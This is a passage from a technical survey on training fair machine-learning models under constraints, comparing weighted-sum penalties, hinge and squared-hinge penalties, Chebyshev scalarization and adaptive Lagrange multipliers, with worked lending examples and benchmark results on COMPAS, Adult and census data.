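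The continuity condition rules out raw acceptance rates for models with continuous parameters, because these rates jump when a score crosses the cutoff. The last condition, that the set is bounded, fails for a network with the common ReLU activation unless the bank limits the size of the parameters. In such a network, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by any positive number, divide those coming out by the same number, and leave every prediction unchanged. Closing the gap exactly with finite coefficients requires further conditions on the first and second derivatives. The theory also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the augmented objective, which remains non-convex for a network.

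Boero and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data. Their constraints limit how much predictions change when someone's protected attributes change, rather than the gap between groups. The standard adaptive weights oscillated, while the augmented version was much steadier. Its last model was slightly more accurate than the standard method's, and the share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Drawing at random among the standard method's successive models gave similar results, but Boero and colleagues reject this as impractical because one would have to store and deploy them all. The experiment shows that the quadratic term stabilized training, but not that a dent caused the oscillation.

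### Penalizing the worse of two terms

Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that most methods that add fairness to training use weighted sums and therefore miss the dents. They propose Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the larger of two weighted terms instead of their sum:

$$\min_w \; \max\bigl\{a\,(L(w) - L_{\min}),\; b\,C(w)\bigr\}.$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss any model achieves. With $a = b = 1$, the four classifiers have values 0.20 (A), 0.08 (B), 0.10 (C) and 0.07 (D), so this method selects D. In the cosine example, the two terms are equal at the minimum, where $\tan x = a/b$, so each point on the curve is the minimum for some choice of $a$ and $b$.

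*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) has a similar example with three decision policies and two kinds of fairness. The weighted sum finds only two of the policies and misses the one with the highest value, while a Chebyshev method finds all three.

The bank still can't enter its tolerance directly. To reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ in the cosine example, it would need $b/a = \sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}/\varepsilon$, which it can calculate only because it knows the trade-off curve. Chebyshev scalarization also loses part of Everett's guarantee. If the fairness term is larger, two models with equal gaps tie even if one has a higher loss, so the solution may not have the lowest loss for its gap. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* adds a tie-breaking step.

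Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks for each setting, using census income and reoffending data. For each method, they counted the models that no other model from that method beat on one measure without being worse on the other. The better version of their method produced 44, 33 and 89 such models in three settings, compared with 13, 9 and 27 for an adversarial method. This supports their method as a whole, but they didn't test a weighted sum of the same two terms, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from reaching dents in the trade-off curve. They also report that many weights gave nearly identical models and that training often returned models that others beat on both measures, probably because optimization was imperfect.

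### When the duality gap is small

Researchers who use adaptive multipliers reply that a rich enough model class behaves almost like the set of all functions, for which the problem has no duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) and *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) develop this argument.

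The simplest version of the argument has four assumptions. First, the loss and the gap are convex functions of the predictions. Second, changing the predictions by $\nu$ changes the loss and the gap by at most $M\nu$ each. Third, for every function, the class contains a model whose predictions are within $\nu$ of the function's. Fourth, some function has a gap below $\varepsilon - M\nu$. Let $T_{\text{all}}$ be the trade-off curve for all functions.

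1. Over all functions the problem is convex, so the best lower bound equals $T_{\text{all}}(\varepsilon)$. For the model class the bound is at least as high, because there are fewer models to minimize over.
2. Take the best function at the tighter tolerance $\varepsilon - M\nu$. The class contains a model within $\nu$ of it, whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and whose loss is at most $T_{\text{all}}(\varepsilon - M\nu) + M\nu$.
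3. If $\lambda'$ is the multiplier at the tighter tolerance, convexity gives $T_{\text{all}}(\varepsilon - M\nu) \le T_{\text{all}}(\varepsilon) + \lambda' M\nu$.

The duality gap of the model class is therefore at most $(1 + \lambda')\,M\nu$, which is 0.01 when $M = 1$, $\lambda' = 1$ and $\nu = 0.005$.

This is a good reason not to expect deep dents in the trade-off curves of large networks when the gap is a difference between average scores. It doesn't directly apply to accept-or-reject decisions, where tiny changes in many scores near the cutoff can change the acceptance rate a lot. If applicants' features vary continuously, a sufficiently flexible rule could imitate a lottery without using randomness, for instance by choosing between B and C based on the last digit of an applicant's income, though few people would find this less arbitrary than a lottery. Boero and colleagues also note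 that the remainder from the approximation doesn't shrink with more data.

A small duality gap also doesn't guarantee a usable model. Elenter and colleagues stress that the bound applies to the optimal value, and the penalized solution may still be far from meeting the constraints. They also bound the violation, but only under additional conditions, including linearly independent constraint gradients. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) explains that without convexity, the best weight may determine only an average over several near-minimizers, even if the duality gap is zero. For example, at a weight of 0.875, the right average of classifiers B and C has a fairness gap of 0.06, but B alone breaks the tolerance and C alone has an error of 0.20.

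### Dents in real trade-off curves

The evidence on how often real fairness problems have dents is mostly indirect. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) reports that the weighted sum failed in all but one of its test cases, and warns that fairness research relying on weighted sums may be producing models that are not optimal trade-offs. The warning is too strong for exact minimizers, which by Everett's theorem are always optimal trade-offs if the weight is positive. The test cases also have non-convex functions or constraints that make them hard for a weighted sum, so the failure rate is weak evidence about loans or hiring.

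Nachum and Jiang's experiments bear more directly on the question. They trained logistic regression on census incomes, crime rates in US communities and the COMPAS data, then searched exhaustively for the best cutoffs at each tolerance. In most cases, the cutoffs moved back and forth as the tolerance grew. They proved that this can't happen if each group's error is a convex function of its acceptance rate (or of its true positive rate, for equal opportunity) and the bank can randomize at the cutoff, so at least one of those conditions probably failed on the real data. But small irregularities in a finite sample can cause such reversals, and a group's error curve can be non-convex without producing a dent in the overall trade-off curve. Measuring the dents requires the lowest error at each tolerance. The same searches would have given those errors, but Nachum and Jiang plotted the cutoffs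 instead.

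## When does a penalty hit a stated tolerance exactly?

A weighted sum has no tolerance in its formula, so a bank that uses one has to find a weight that happens to give the right gap. At a dent in the trade-off curve, no such weight exists. A violation penalty contains the tolerance and applies only to the part of the gap above it. With $\beta$ for the weight, the two common versions are the hinge,

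$$L(w) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\; C(w) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

and the squared hinge,

$$L(w) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\; C(w) - \varepsilon\bigr)^2.$$

The hinge is usually an exact penalty, meaning that the minimizers of the penalized objective solve the constrained problem with tolerance $\varepsilon$ once the weight $\beta$ passes a finite threshold. The squared hinge generally isn't exact at any weight.

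### Two equal groups and a tolerance of 0.05

In the earlier example with two equal groups and squared error, shrinking the gap from $g$ to $e$ adds $0.25\,(g-e)^2$ to the loss. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the base gap is larger.

Under the hinge, the best gap is never below 0.05, because the penalty is already zero there and a smaller gap only raises the loss. Above 0.05, the derivative of the total with respect to $e$ is

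$$-0.5\,(g-e) + \beta,$$

which is smallest at $e = 0.05$. If it is not negative at that point, the total rises from there on, and the minimum is at exactly 0.05. This happens when

$$\beta \ge 0.5\,(g - 0.05).$$

The threshold is therefore 0.025 for a base gap of 0.10, 0.075 for 0.20 and 0.175 for 0.40. Below the threshold, the hinge leaves a gap of $g - 2\beta$, the same gap that a linear weighted sum leaves with the same weight.

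Under the squared hinge, the derivative above 0.05 is $-0.5\,(g-e) + 2\beta\,(e - 0.05)$. Setting it to zero gives the excess over the tolerance,

$$e - 0.05 = \frac{0.25\,(g - 0.05)}{0.25 + \beta},$$

which is positive for every finite $\beta$.

| Base gap | Gap with hinge, $\beta = 0.075$ | Gap with hinge, $\beta = 0.2$ | Gap with squared hinge, $\beta = 0.75$ | Gap with squared hinge, $\beta = 7.25$ |
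|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0517 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0875 | 0.0550 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1375 | 0.0617 |

At $\beta = 0.2$ the hinge gives the stated tolerance in all three rows, and so would any larger weight, so the bank only has to make the weight large enough. A linear weighted sum with the same weight would close all three gaps completely, which is stricter than the regulator asked and reduces accuracy more.

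The squared hinge leaves the gap above the tolerance the bank wants, and the bank could compensate by putting a stricter tolerance in the formula. With a base gap of 0.20 and $\beta = 7.25$, a tolerance of 0.0448 in the formula gives a gap of 0.05. But the right correction depends on the base gap, so with a base gap of 0.40 and the same settings, the gap would be 0.0567.

### Why the kink matters

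The hinge penalty has a kink at the tolerance, where its slope jumps from zero to $\beta$. With a base gap of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and $\beta = 0.2$, widening the gap slightly from 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.075 per unit of gap but raises the penalty by 0.2 per unit. Narrowing it slightly raises the loss by 0.075 per unit and leaves the penalty at zero. Either change raises the total, so the minimum is exactly at the tolerance.

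The squared hinge has a slope of zero at the tolerance. The first bit of excess therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty but still lowers the loss at a rate of 0.075, so the minimum is always slightly above the tolerance. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that a squared penalty typically leaves a violation of about the Lagrange multiplier divided by the weight. (The chapter puts half the weight in front of the square, so in the notation used here the violation is about the multiplier divided by $2\beta$.)

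Dolgopolik (2018) explains in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* why a smooth penalty rarely hits a stated tolerance exactly. The penalty is at its minimum, zero, wherever the model meets the constraint, so its derivative there is also zero. A constrained solution can therefore minimize the sum of the loss and the penalty only if the derivative of the loss is also zero there, which is rarely true when the constraint has any effect.

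A penalty on the absolute gap is a hinge with a tolerance of zero, since the absolute gap is never negative. Its kink is at zero, and its threshold in the example is $0.5g$. The kink is why a linear weighted sum could close a gap completely and a squared one couldn't. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) puts both cases in one formula, with an absolute value for each quantity that must equal zero and a hinge for each quantity that must stay below a limit.

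### The rule for convex problems

For convex problems, the threshold is the largest Lagrange multiplier. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) proves this in both directions. The argument is short when there is a single gap. Let $w^*$ be the constrained solution, $\lambda^*$ its multiplier, and $v(w) = \max(0, C(w) - \varepsilon)$ the violation.

1. The supporting line of the trade-off curve gives $L(w^*) \le L(w) + \lambda^*\,(C(w) - \varepsilon)$ for every $w$. The right side is at most $L(w) + \lambda^* v(w)$.
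2. If $\beta \ge \lambda^*$, it follows that $L(w^*) \le L(w) + \beta\, v(w)$. Since $w^*$ has no violation, it minimizes the hinge objective.
3. Let $\hat w$ be any other minimizer at a weight $\beta > \lambda^*$. Then $L(\hat w) + \beta\, v(\hat w) = L(w^*) \le L(\hat w) + \lambda^* v(\hat w)$, so $(\beta - \lambda^*)\,v(\hat w) \le 0$. The violation must be zero, and $\hat w$ has the same loss as $w^*$.

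Step 3 needs a weight strictly above the multiplier. In the earlier lending example, the trade-off curve was straight between gaps of 0.10 and 0.20, with a slope of −0.05, so no weighted sum could make 0.15 the only optimal gap. A hinge penalty with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ does this at any weight above 0.05. At exactly 0.05, all gaps from 0.15 to 0.20 are equally good.

If there are several constraints and the penalty adds up their violations, the common weight must exceed the largest multiplier. For multipliers of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, a weight just above 0.05 is enough. If the penalty averages the three violations instead, the weight must exceed three times that, 0.15. If it counts only the largest violation, the weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers, 0.10. This follows from a more general rule in *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. In *Stochastic Compositional Optimization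 via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe*, Chayti and Fakhouri (2026) give the rule for summed violations, list fairness-constrained classification as one of its uses, and warn that without convexity the rule holds only locally.

The bank doesn't know the multiplier before training, but for convex problems the earlier upper bound on the weight is also an upper bound on the multiplier. For a base gap of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.05, that bound was 0.20, which is a poor estimate of the 0.075 that a weighted sum needs. It is good enough for the hinge, because any weight above 0.20 gives a gap of exactly 0.05. Mangasarian's theorem requires that some model be strictly within the tolerance only when the constraints are nonlinear, so it also covers a tolerance of zero when the signed gap is linear in the parameters.

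### Dents and local thresholds

The hinge can also reach tolerances inside a dent. By comparing totals, one finds that a constrained solution $w^*$ minimizes the hinge objective if and only if

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{L(w^*) - L(w)}{C(w) - \varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } w \text{ with } C(w) > \varepsilon.$$

For a weighted sum, the weight also had an upper limit, because a large weight favored models with gaps smaller than the tolerance. The hinge removes that limit because it is zero for every gap below the tolerance.

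Among the four classifiers from the discussion of dents, D (error 0.17, gap 0.05) was the best at a tolerance of 0.06, but it did not minimize any weighted sum of error and gap. With the hinge, the ratio is $0.07/0.14 = 0.5$ for classifier A and $0.04/0.02 = 2$ for classifier B, so D has the lowest total at any weight above 2.

The same condition shows that a finite threshold exists even for raw acceptance rates on a finite dataset. With 1,000 applicants in each group and a tolerance of 0.05, any gap that exceeds the tolerance does so by at least 0.001. Exceeding the tolerance can't lower the error rate by more than 1, so a weight above 1,000 is always enough. This is of limited use for training, because raw acceptance rates are flat almost everywhere and so provide no useful gradient.

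Without convexity, the multiplier guarantees only a local minimum. Dolgopolik proves that the penalty is locally exact precisely when the same ratio, restricted to models very close to $w^*$, is finite, and that the local threshold is then this ratio or zero, whichever is larger. In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, with loss $\cos x$ and constraint $\sin x \le 0.6$, the local threshold is the multiplier, 0.75. But the constrained solution has a loss of 0.8, while the endpoint $x = \pi/2$ has a loss of 0 and a violation of 0.4, so the hinge is globally exact only above $0.8/0.4 = 2$.

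Even then, training can fail to reach the constrained solution. For $x$ above that solution, the derivative of the hinge objective is $-\sin x + \beta \cos x$, which is negative when $\tan x > \beta$. At $\beta = 3$, a downhill method that starts above about 1.25 moves to $\pi/2$ and stops there, where the constraint is badly violated. Raising $\beta$ shrinks this range of starting points but never eliminates it, because the slope of $\sin x$ is zero at $\pi/2$.

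### A guarantee for non-convex training

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, rule out such traps by assumption. Their loss and constraints need only be weakly convex, which means that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector makes them convex. For $m$ constraints $h_k(w) \le 0$, where $h_k$ could be a gap minus its tolerance, they minimize

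$$L(w) + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \max\bigl(0,\, h_k(w)\bigr).$$

Their regularity condition is that wherever a model violates any constraint, the gradient of the average violation has a length of at least some $\delta > 0$. A small change in the parameters can then always reduce the violation at a rate of at least $\delta$. Let $L_F$ be the steepest slope of the loss, and let $\tau$ be the accuracy of training. The theorem requires

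$$\beta > \frac{L_F + \tau}{\delta}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has found a point where the gradient of the whole objective is no longer than $\tau$, but where the model violates a constraint. The gradient of the penalty has a length of at least $\beta\delta$ there, and the gradient of the loss has a length of at most $L_F$. Their sum is at least $\beta\delta - L_F$ long, which is more than $\tau$. So no such point exists, and every point with a small enough gradient meets all the constraints. (Where functions have kinks, the proof uses subgradients, which are the slopes of lines that locally support the graph.)

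If we treat the remaining gap in the two-group example as the only parameter, $\delta$ is 1. With a base gap of 0.20, the steepest slope of the loss is 0.10. The theorem therefore requires a weight just above 0.10, while the true threshold is 0.075.

Yang, Li and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods generally can't solve non-convex constrained problems without a condition of this kind. They add that the condition may only need to hold at models that slightly violate the constraint, if training starts from a permitted model and takes small steps. For a single constraint, under an assumption about how its slope grows with the violation, they show that $\delta$ can be $\sqrt{2c\mu}$, where $\mu$ measures that growth and $c$ is a margin by which some model stays below the limit. A fairness gap can't be negative, so $c$ is at most the tolerance. If $c$ equals the tolerance, dividing the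 tolerance by four halves this $\delta$ and roughly doubles the weight the theorem requires.

The guarantee applies to a point at a distance of order $\tau$ from the trained model, so the model itself may slightly exceed a tolerance. This allowance is necessary because of the kinks. The slope of $|x|$, for example, is 1 or −1 at any nonzero $x$, however small. Training also relies on random samples, so the nearby point meets the constraints to within $\tau$ only with high probability. That point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a constrained solution, but it need not be even a local minimum, and another permitted model may have a much lower loss.

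### The experiment with ROC curves

Yang, Li and colleagues tested the hinge penalty on a demanding fairness requirement, that two groups' ROC curves nearly match. A ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the decision threshold varies. At each of seven thresholds, the groups could differ by at most 0.005 in each rate, which gives 14 constraints. To make the rates differentiable, they replaced each yes-or-no decision with a smooth function of the score. The objective was a similarly smoothed AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

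The datasets were Adult (census incomes, with men and women as the groups), COMPAS (reoffending, with Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants) and CheXpert (chest X-rays, with men and women). The models were small neural networks for Adult and COMPAS and a large image network for CheXpert. Each method ran for 60 passes through the data, with five random seeds. The researchers tried hinge weights from 1 to 100 and squared-hinge weights from 10 to 1,000.

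On Adult, the hinge satisfied all the constraints at $\beta = 20$, while the squared hinge needed $\beta = 800$. These weights are in different units, so their ratio of 40 means little by itself. It is more useful to compare the penalties' slopes, which determine how strongly each one discourages a violation $v$. Before both are divided by 14, the slope is 20 for the hinge and $1{,}600\,v$ for the squared hinge. The squared hinge therefore has the smaller slope for violations below 0.0125, which is two and a half times the tolerance. When both methods satisfied the constraints about equally well, the hinge had the better AUC. It was at least competitive with a slower method that solves a series of convex subproblems.

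A weight of 20 worked, although the theorem only guarantees much larger weights. For several constraints, Yang, Li and colleagues show that the regularity condition holds with $\delta = \sigma/m$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of constraint gradients and $m$ is the number of constraints. A small $\sigma$ means some combination of the gradients nearly cancels out. On Adult, they measured $\sigma$ at four points in training and found values between 0.00010 and 0.00065. With 14 constraints and the smallest of these values, the theorem requires a weight of about 139,000 times the steepest slope of the loss. The measurements support the assumption that $\sigma$ is positive, but a bank couldn't have used them to predict that 20 would be enough.

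The second task was to adapt an image model to recognize foggy driving scenes without getting worse in five other weather conditions. The smallest measured singular value was about 16, so the same formula gives a required weight of only about 0.3 times the steepest slope. The hinge penalty satisfied the constraints at a weight of 10, and the squared hinge again needed 800.

### The price of exactness

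The kink that makes the hinge exact also makes it harder to minimize, because the slope doesn't shrink as training approaches the solution. Suppose the bank adjusts the gap in the two-group example by gradient descent, with a step size of 0.02 and a base gap of 0.20. One step from just above 0.05 lowers the gap to about 0.0475 at $\beta = 0.2$ and to about 0.012 at $\beta = 2$. After the larger drop, minimizing the loss takes about 23 steps to bring the gap back up to 0.05. Both weights have the same minimizer, but gradient descent needs much smaller steps to find it with the larger weight.

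The theorem of Yang, Li and colleagues bounds the number of training steps by a constant times $\beta^6/\tau^6$, so doubling the weight $\beta$ or halving $\tau$ multiplies the bound by 64. The rate $1/\tau^6$ matches the best earlier methods for problems of this kind. An earlier squared-hinge method has a rate of $1/\tau^7$ and requires smooth functions. Without smoothness, a squared hinge would raise the bound to order $1/\tau^{12}$, because it needs a weight of order $1/\tau$ to bring the violation down to $\tau$.

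Large weights also make the squared hinge poorly conditioned, meaning that its objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. In the two-group example, the curvature above the tolerance is $0.5 + 2\beta$, and the curvature times the excess always equals $0.5\,(g - \varepsilon)$. For a base gap of 0.20, an excess of 0.005 therefore implies a curvature of 15, and an excess of 0.001 implies 75, compared with 0.5 without a penalty. In the second case, gradient descent must take steps 150 times shorter to remain stable, which slows its progress in every direction that the penalty doesn't affect. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, other common methods, such as quasi-Newton and conjugate gradient, also perform poorly here. Newton's method is less affected by the conditioning, but its quadratic approximation is accurate only very close to the solution.

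A compromise is to round off the kink. The smoothed hinge is quadratic for violations up to a small width $s$ and linear beyond it. With $\beta = 0.2$, $s = 0.01$ and a base gap of 0.20, it leaves an excess of 0.0037. The excess stays below $s$ when the weight is above the multiplier, so the bank can keep the gap under 0.05 by stating a tolerance of 0.04. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that a smoothed penalty meets the constraints to within a chosen margin at a finite weight, which is a constant multiple of the threshold for the unsmoothed penalty.

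Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this rounding in *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* to improve the rate to $1/\tau^5$. The bound also grows more slowly as $\delta$ shrinks, as $1/\delta^4$ instead of $1/\delta^6$, which matters for data like Adult. Smoothing lets them use momentum, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones and is standard in deep learning. They repeated the ROC experiment on Adult and COMPAS and got a higher AUC than with the plain hinge, with similar violations. But they also switched to adaptive step sizes, so the smoothing may not explain the whole gain. They report that the plain hinge failed to train the transformer in their driving-scene experiment, so they left it out of that comparison. Yang, Li and colleagues had reported success with the plain hinge on a similar task with the same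 images.

The remaining difficulty is choosing a weight above the threshold. The simplest approach is to start with a moderate weight and multiply it by 5 or 10 whenever the trained model exceeds the tolerance. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that this can take many rounds if the first weight is too small, and that a weight that is far too large makes the objective hard to minimize. Nonsmooth penalties fell out of favor in the 1990s because the weight was hard to choose. Interest has since revived, partly because they can handle degenerate problems, such as those with redundant constraints. Newer rules for updating the weight have also largely overcome the difficulty of choosing it, at least in some implementations.

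The bank can tell whether the penalty worked without knowing the threshold. If a global minimizer of the hinge objective has a gap within the tolerance, its violation is zero, so by Everett's theorem no permitted model has a lower loss. The minimizer therefore solves the constrained problem for the regulator's stated tolerance, even if its gap is smaller than that tolerance. If its gap is above the tolerance and some other model meets the tolerance, the weight was too small. This test is less conclusive for a neural network, because a gap above the tolerance could also mean that training stopped at a poor local minimum, which a larger weight may not fix.

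## Why do practitioners use penalties, and what do they cost?

A hinge penalty or a constrained algorithm lets a bank enter its tolerance directly. Many practitioners instead add the whole gap to the loss with a fixed weight, check the gap after training, and retrain with another weight if the gap is too large or needlessly small. Each run is simple, but the bank may need many.

### What a fixed penalty saves

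Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties but acknowledge their practical advantages. The objective is a single number, so an engineer can add the fairness term without changing the optimizer or the rest of the training code. The engineer doesn't have to update extra variables or project the parameters back onto a permitted set after each step. The loss and the fairness term only have to be differentiable. Each step takes about as long as in ordinary training, because one backward pass (the computation that finds the gradient) covers both terms.

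Existing software can sometimes solve the penalized problem without new code. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) converts a penalty on differences in true positive rates into costs for classifying each person, and then into record weights for ordinary classification. Take the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Each mistake adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the error rate. Suppose A has the higher true positive rate and the penalty weight is 0.1. Accepting one more repaying applicant in A avoids a mistake but raises A's rate by 1/50, which adds 0.002 to the penalty, so the sum of the error rate and the penalty falls by 0.003. Accepting one more in B raises the lower rate by 1/40, which takes 0.0025 off the penalty, so the sum falls by 0.0075. As long as A keeps the higher rate, the bank gets the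 same objective, apart from a constant, if it counts mistakes on repaying applicants 0.6 times in A and 1.5 times in B, and all other mistakes once.

A penalized run also returns a model when the tolerance is impossible to meet. This occurs mainly when the bank combines its fairness limit with others, such as a minimum accuracy, because giving everyone the same prediction closes any single gap in predictions. A constrained solver then has no solution to return. The penalized run returns a compromise that the bank might find useful, but the bank gets no warning that its limits conflict.

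Penalties also have well-known drawbacks. *CG4AI* (2026), which proposes another way to train models under constraints, describes penalties as easy to implement but says that their weights need careful tuning and that they can't guarantee the finished model meets the constraints.

### The search for a weight

The bank can find a weight by bisection if the gap never grows as the weight rises, which is true of exact minimizers. The bank starts with one weight that is too small and one that is too large, then trains a model at a weight between them. This weight becomes the lower end of the range if the model's gap exceeds the tolerance, and the upper end otherwise.

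In the example with two equal groups, the gap was $0.20 - 2\lambda$, and a weight of 0.20 was certain to be large enough for a tolerance of 0.05. A weight of 0.10, halfway between 0 and 0.20, closes the gap completely, which is stricter than necessary. A weight of 0.05, halfway between 0 and 0.10, leaves a gap of 0.10, which is too large. A weight of 0.075, halfway between 0.05 and 0.10, leaves a gap of exactly 0.05.

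Most searches for a penalty weight are longer. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an earlier experiment with a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They required that at most 50% of the network's connections stay active, which is a limit on size rather than fairness. The penalty was a weight times the active share. At each step, they tried the geometric mean of the two ends of the current range of weights, and they stopped when the active share was within one percentage point of 50%.

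| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% |
| Step 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| Step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues, citing the earlier experiment, say a constrained method can reach the target in one. The final model was still half a percentage point over the limit, so a company with a strict maximum of 50% would have had to use the model from step 4 or keep searching. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, even with only a quarter of the connections active, so these runs don't show the loss of performance that Ramirez and colleagues say comes from overshooting the target.

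The weight had to be precise. In the last few steps, the active share fell by 7.3 points between weights of 0.178 and 0.274, so the largest weight that gives a share between 49% and 51% is only about 13% above the smallest. A grid from 0.001 to 1 would need about 60 runs to be sure of including one of these weights, while bisection needs at most six after the runs at the two ends.

But bisection can fail with neural networks. If two runs stop at different local minima, the larger weight can have the larger gap, and the search may discard the half of the range that contains the answer. If the tolerance is in a dent of the trade-off curve, the search closes in on the weight where the gap jumps and never finds a model near the tolerance. A grid is safer in these cases. The bank trains one or more models at each weight and keeps the most accurate one that meets the tolerance.

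When there are several fairness gaps, changing one weight also affects the other gaps, so the weights have to be tuned together. A grid with ten values per weight has 10 points for one gap, 100 for two and 10,000 for four. Using one weight for all the gaps avoids this growth, but that weight has to be large enough for the gap that is hardest to close. It may then shrink the others much further than their tolerances require.

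The bank also has to repeat at least part of the search when it retrains on new data, because the implied tolerance depends on the base gap.

### Adaptive multipliers

An adaptive multiplier replaces the search with a rule that changes the weight during a single run. The weight usually starts at zero, and training repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current gap $C(w)$ and subtract the tolerance $\varepsilon$.
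2. Multiply the difference by a step size $\eta$ and add the result to the weight. If the weight becomes negative, set it to zero:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(w) - \varepsilon)\bigr).$$
3. Take an ordinary training step on $L + \lambda C$ with the new weight.

The weight rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls while the gap is below it. It stops changing when the gap equals the tolerance, or settles at zero if the model meets the tolerance without a penalty. A fixed penalty is the case $\eta = 0$, in which the weight stays at its starting value.

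The two-group example shows the effect of the step size. For simplicity, suppose training finds the exact minimum after each change of weight, so the gap is $0.20 - 2\lambda$, or zero if this is negative. The tolerance is 0.05. The adaptive weights start at zero, and the fixed weight is 0.05.

| Round | Gap with fixed weight | Gap with $\eta = 0.25$ | Gap with $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
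| 2 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.10 |

With a step size of 0.25, the excess over the tolerance halves each round, and the weight approaches the Lagrange multiplier, 0.075. With a step size of 1, the weight overshoots, and the gap then alternates between 0 and 0.10 forever.

The bank still has to choose a step size, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is easier than choosing a penalty weight. The step size affects how well training solves the problem, while changing the penalty weight changes the problem itself.

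They tested this on 400 points in two dimensions, using a linear classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Without the requirement, the average was 50%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, both as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes. No fixed weight brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest weights left it at 54% or below, and the next, 2.15, raised it to 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%.

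Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid may well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. It probably would, because the adaptive weight settled at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs. The experiment therefore shows only that a suitable weight was hard to find.

The failures of the five smallest step sizes were predictable. The shortfall was 0.20 at first, so a step size of 0.0001 could raise the weight by only about 0.2 over the 10,000 training steps, far short of 1.83. A step size of 0.001 could have raised it by about 2 if the shortfall had stayed the same, but the shortfall shrank and the weight reached only 1.63. A bank can make this calculation in advance if it has a rough idea of the multiplier. The multiplier depends on the units of the loss, so step sizes have the same scaling problem as penalty weights, but the range that works is much wider, in this case from about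 0.002 to at least 100.

Adapting the weight makes a run only slightly longer. In the same classification task, the median time over five runs was 5.68 seconds with an adaptive weight and 5.40 seconds with a fixed one, a 5.2% increase. For a network with a limit on active connections, the median rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or 1.6%. Both differences are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. A bisection search would take 57 minutes, because it needs seven runs of 8.17 minutes each.

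### Oscillation and noise

Adaptive multipliers can oscillate, as in the earlier cosine example, and the damping that stopped the oscillation there adds at least one more setting for the bank to choose. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the main obstacle to wider use of constraints in deep learning is the lack of a method that works without tuning.

Noise is another problem. Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, so each update of the weight uses the gap in a sample. Suppose a mini-batch has 16 applicants from each group, and the model accepts half of each group overall. The true gap is zero, but the absolute difference between the two sample acceptance rates averages about 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule above would still keep raising the weight.

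The bank can avoid most of this bias by giving each direction of the difference its own multiplier, because positive and negative errors then tend to cancel. The multipliers still fluctuate, but less with larger samples or when the gap is averaged over several mini-batches. Averaging also makes them slower to respond. A fixed penalty on the absolute gap also adds to the loss when the difference is only noise, but its weight can't keep growing.

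Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that keeps growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint, a warning that a fixed penalty doesn't give.

### Tests on census data

The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues compares a fixed penalty with constrained algorithms on US census records. The models predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The constraints limit differences in average loss between groups, so the tolerances are in units of loss, not percentage points.

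The most even-handed comparison uses data from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. The constraints required each group's loss to be within 0.05 of the five-group average. The penalty was a single weight times the sum of the five absolute deviations from that average. SSL-ALM, one of the constrained methods, is a version of the augmented Lagrangian method for mini-batches. The switching subgradient method, another constrained method, takes a step to reduce the violation whenever the model breaks a constraint, and a step to reduce the loss otherwise. The table gives averages over five 60-second runs, measured on validation data that the researchers had set aside for choosing the settings.

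| Method | Setting | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | weight 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Fixed penalty | weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Fixed penalty | weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
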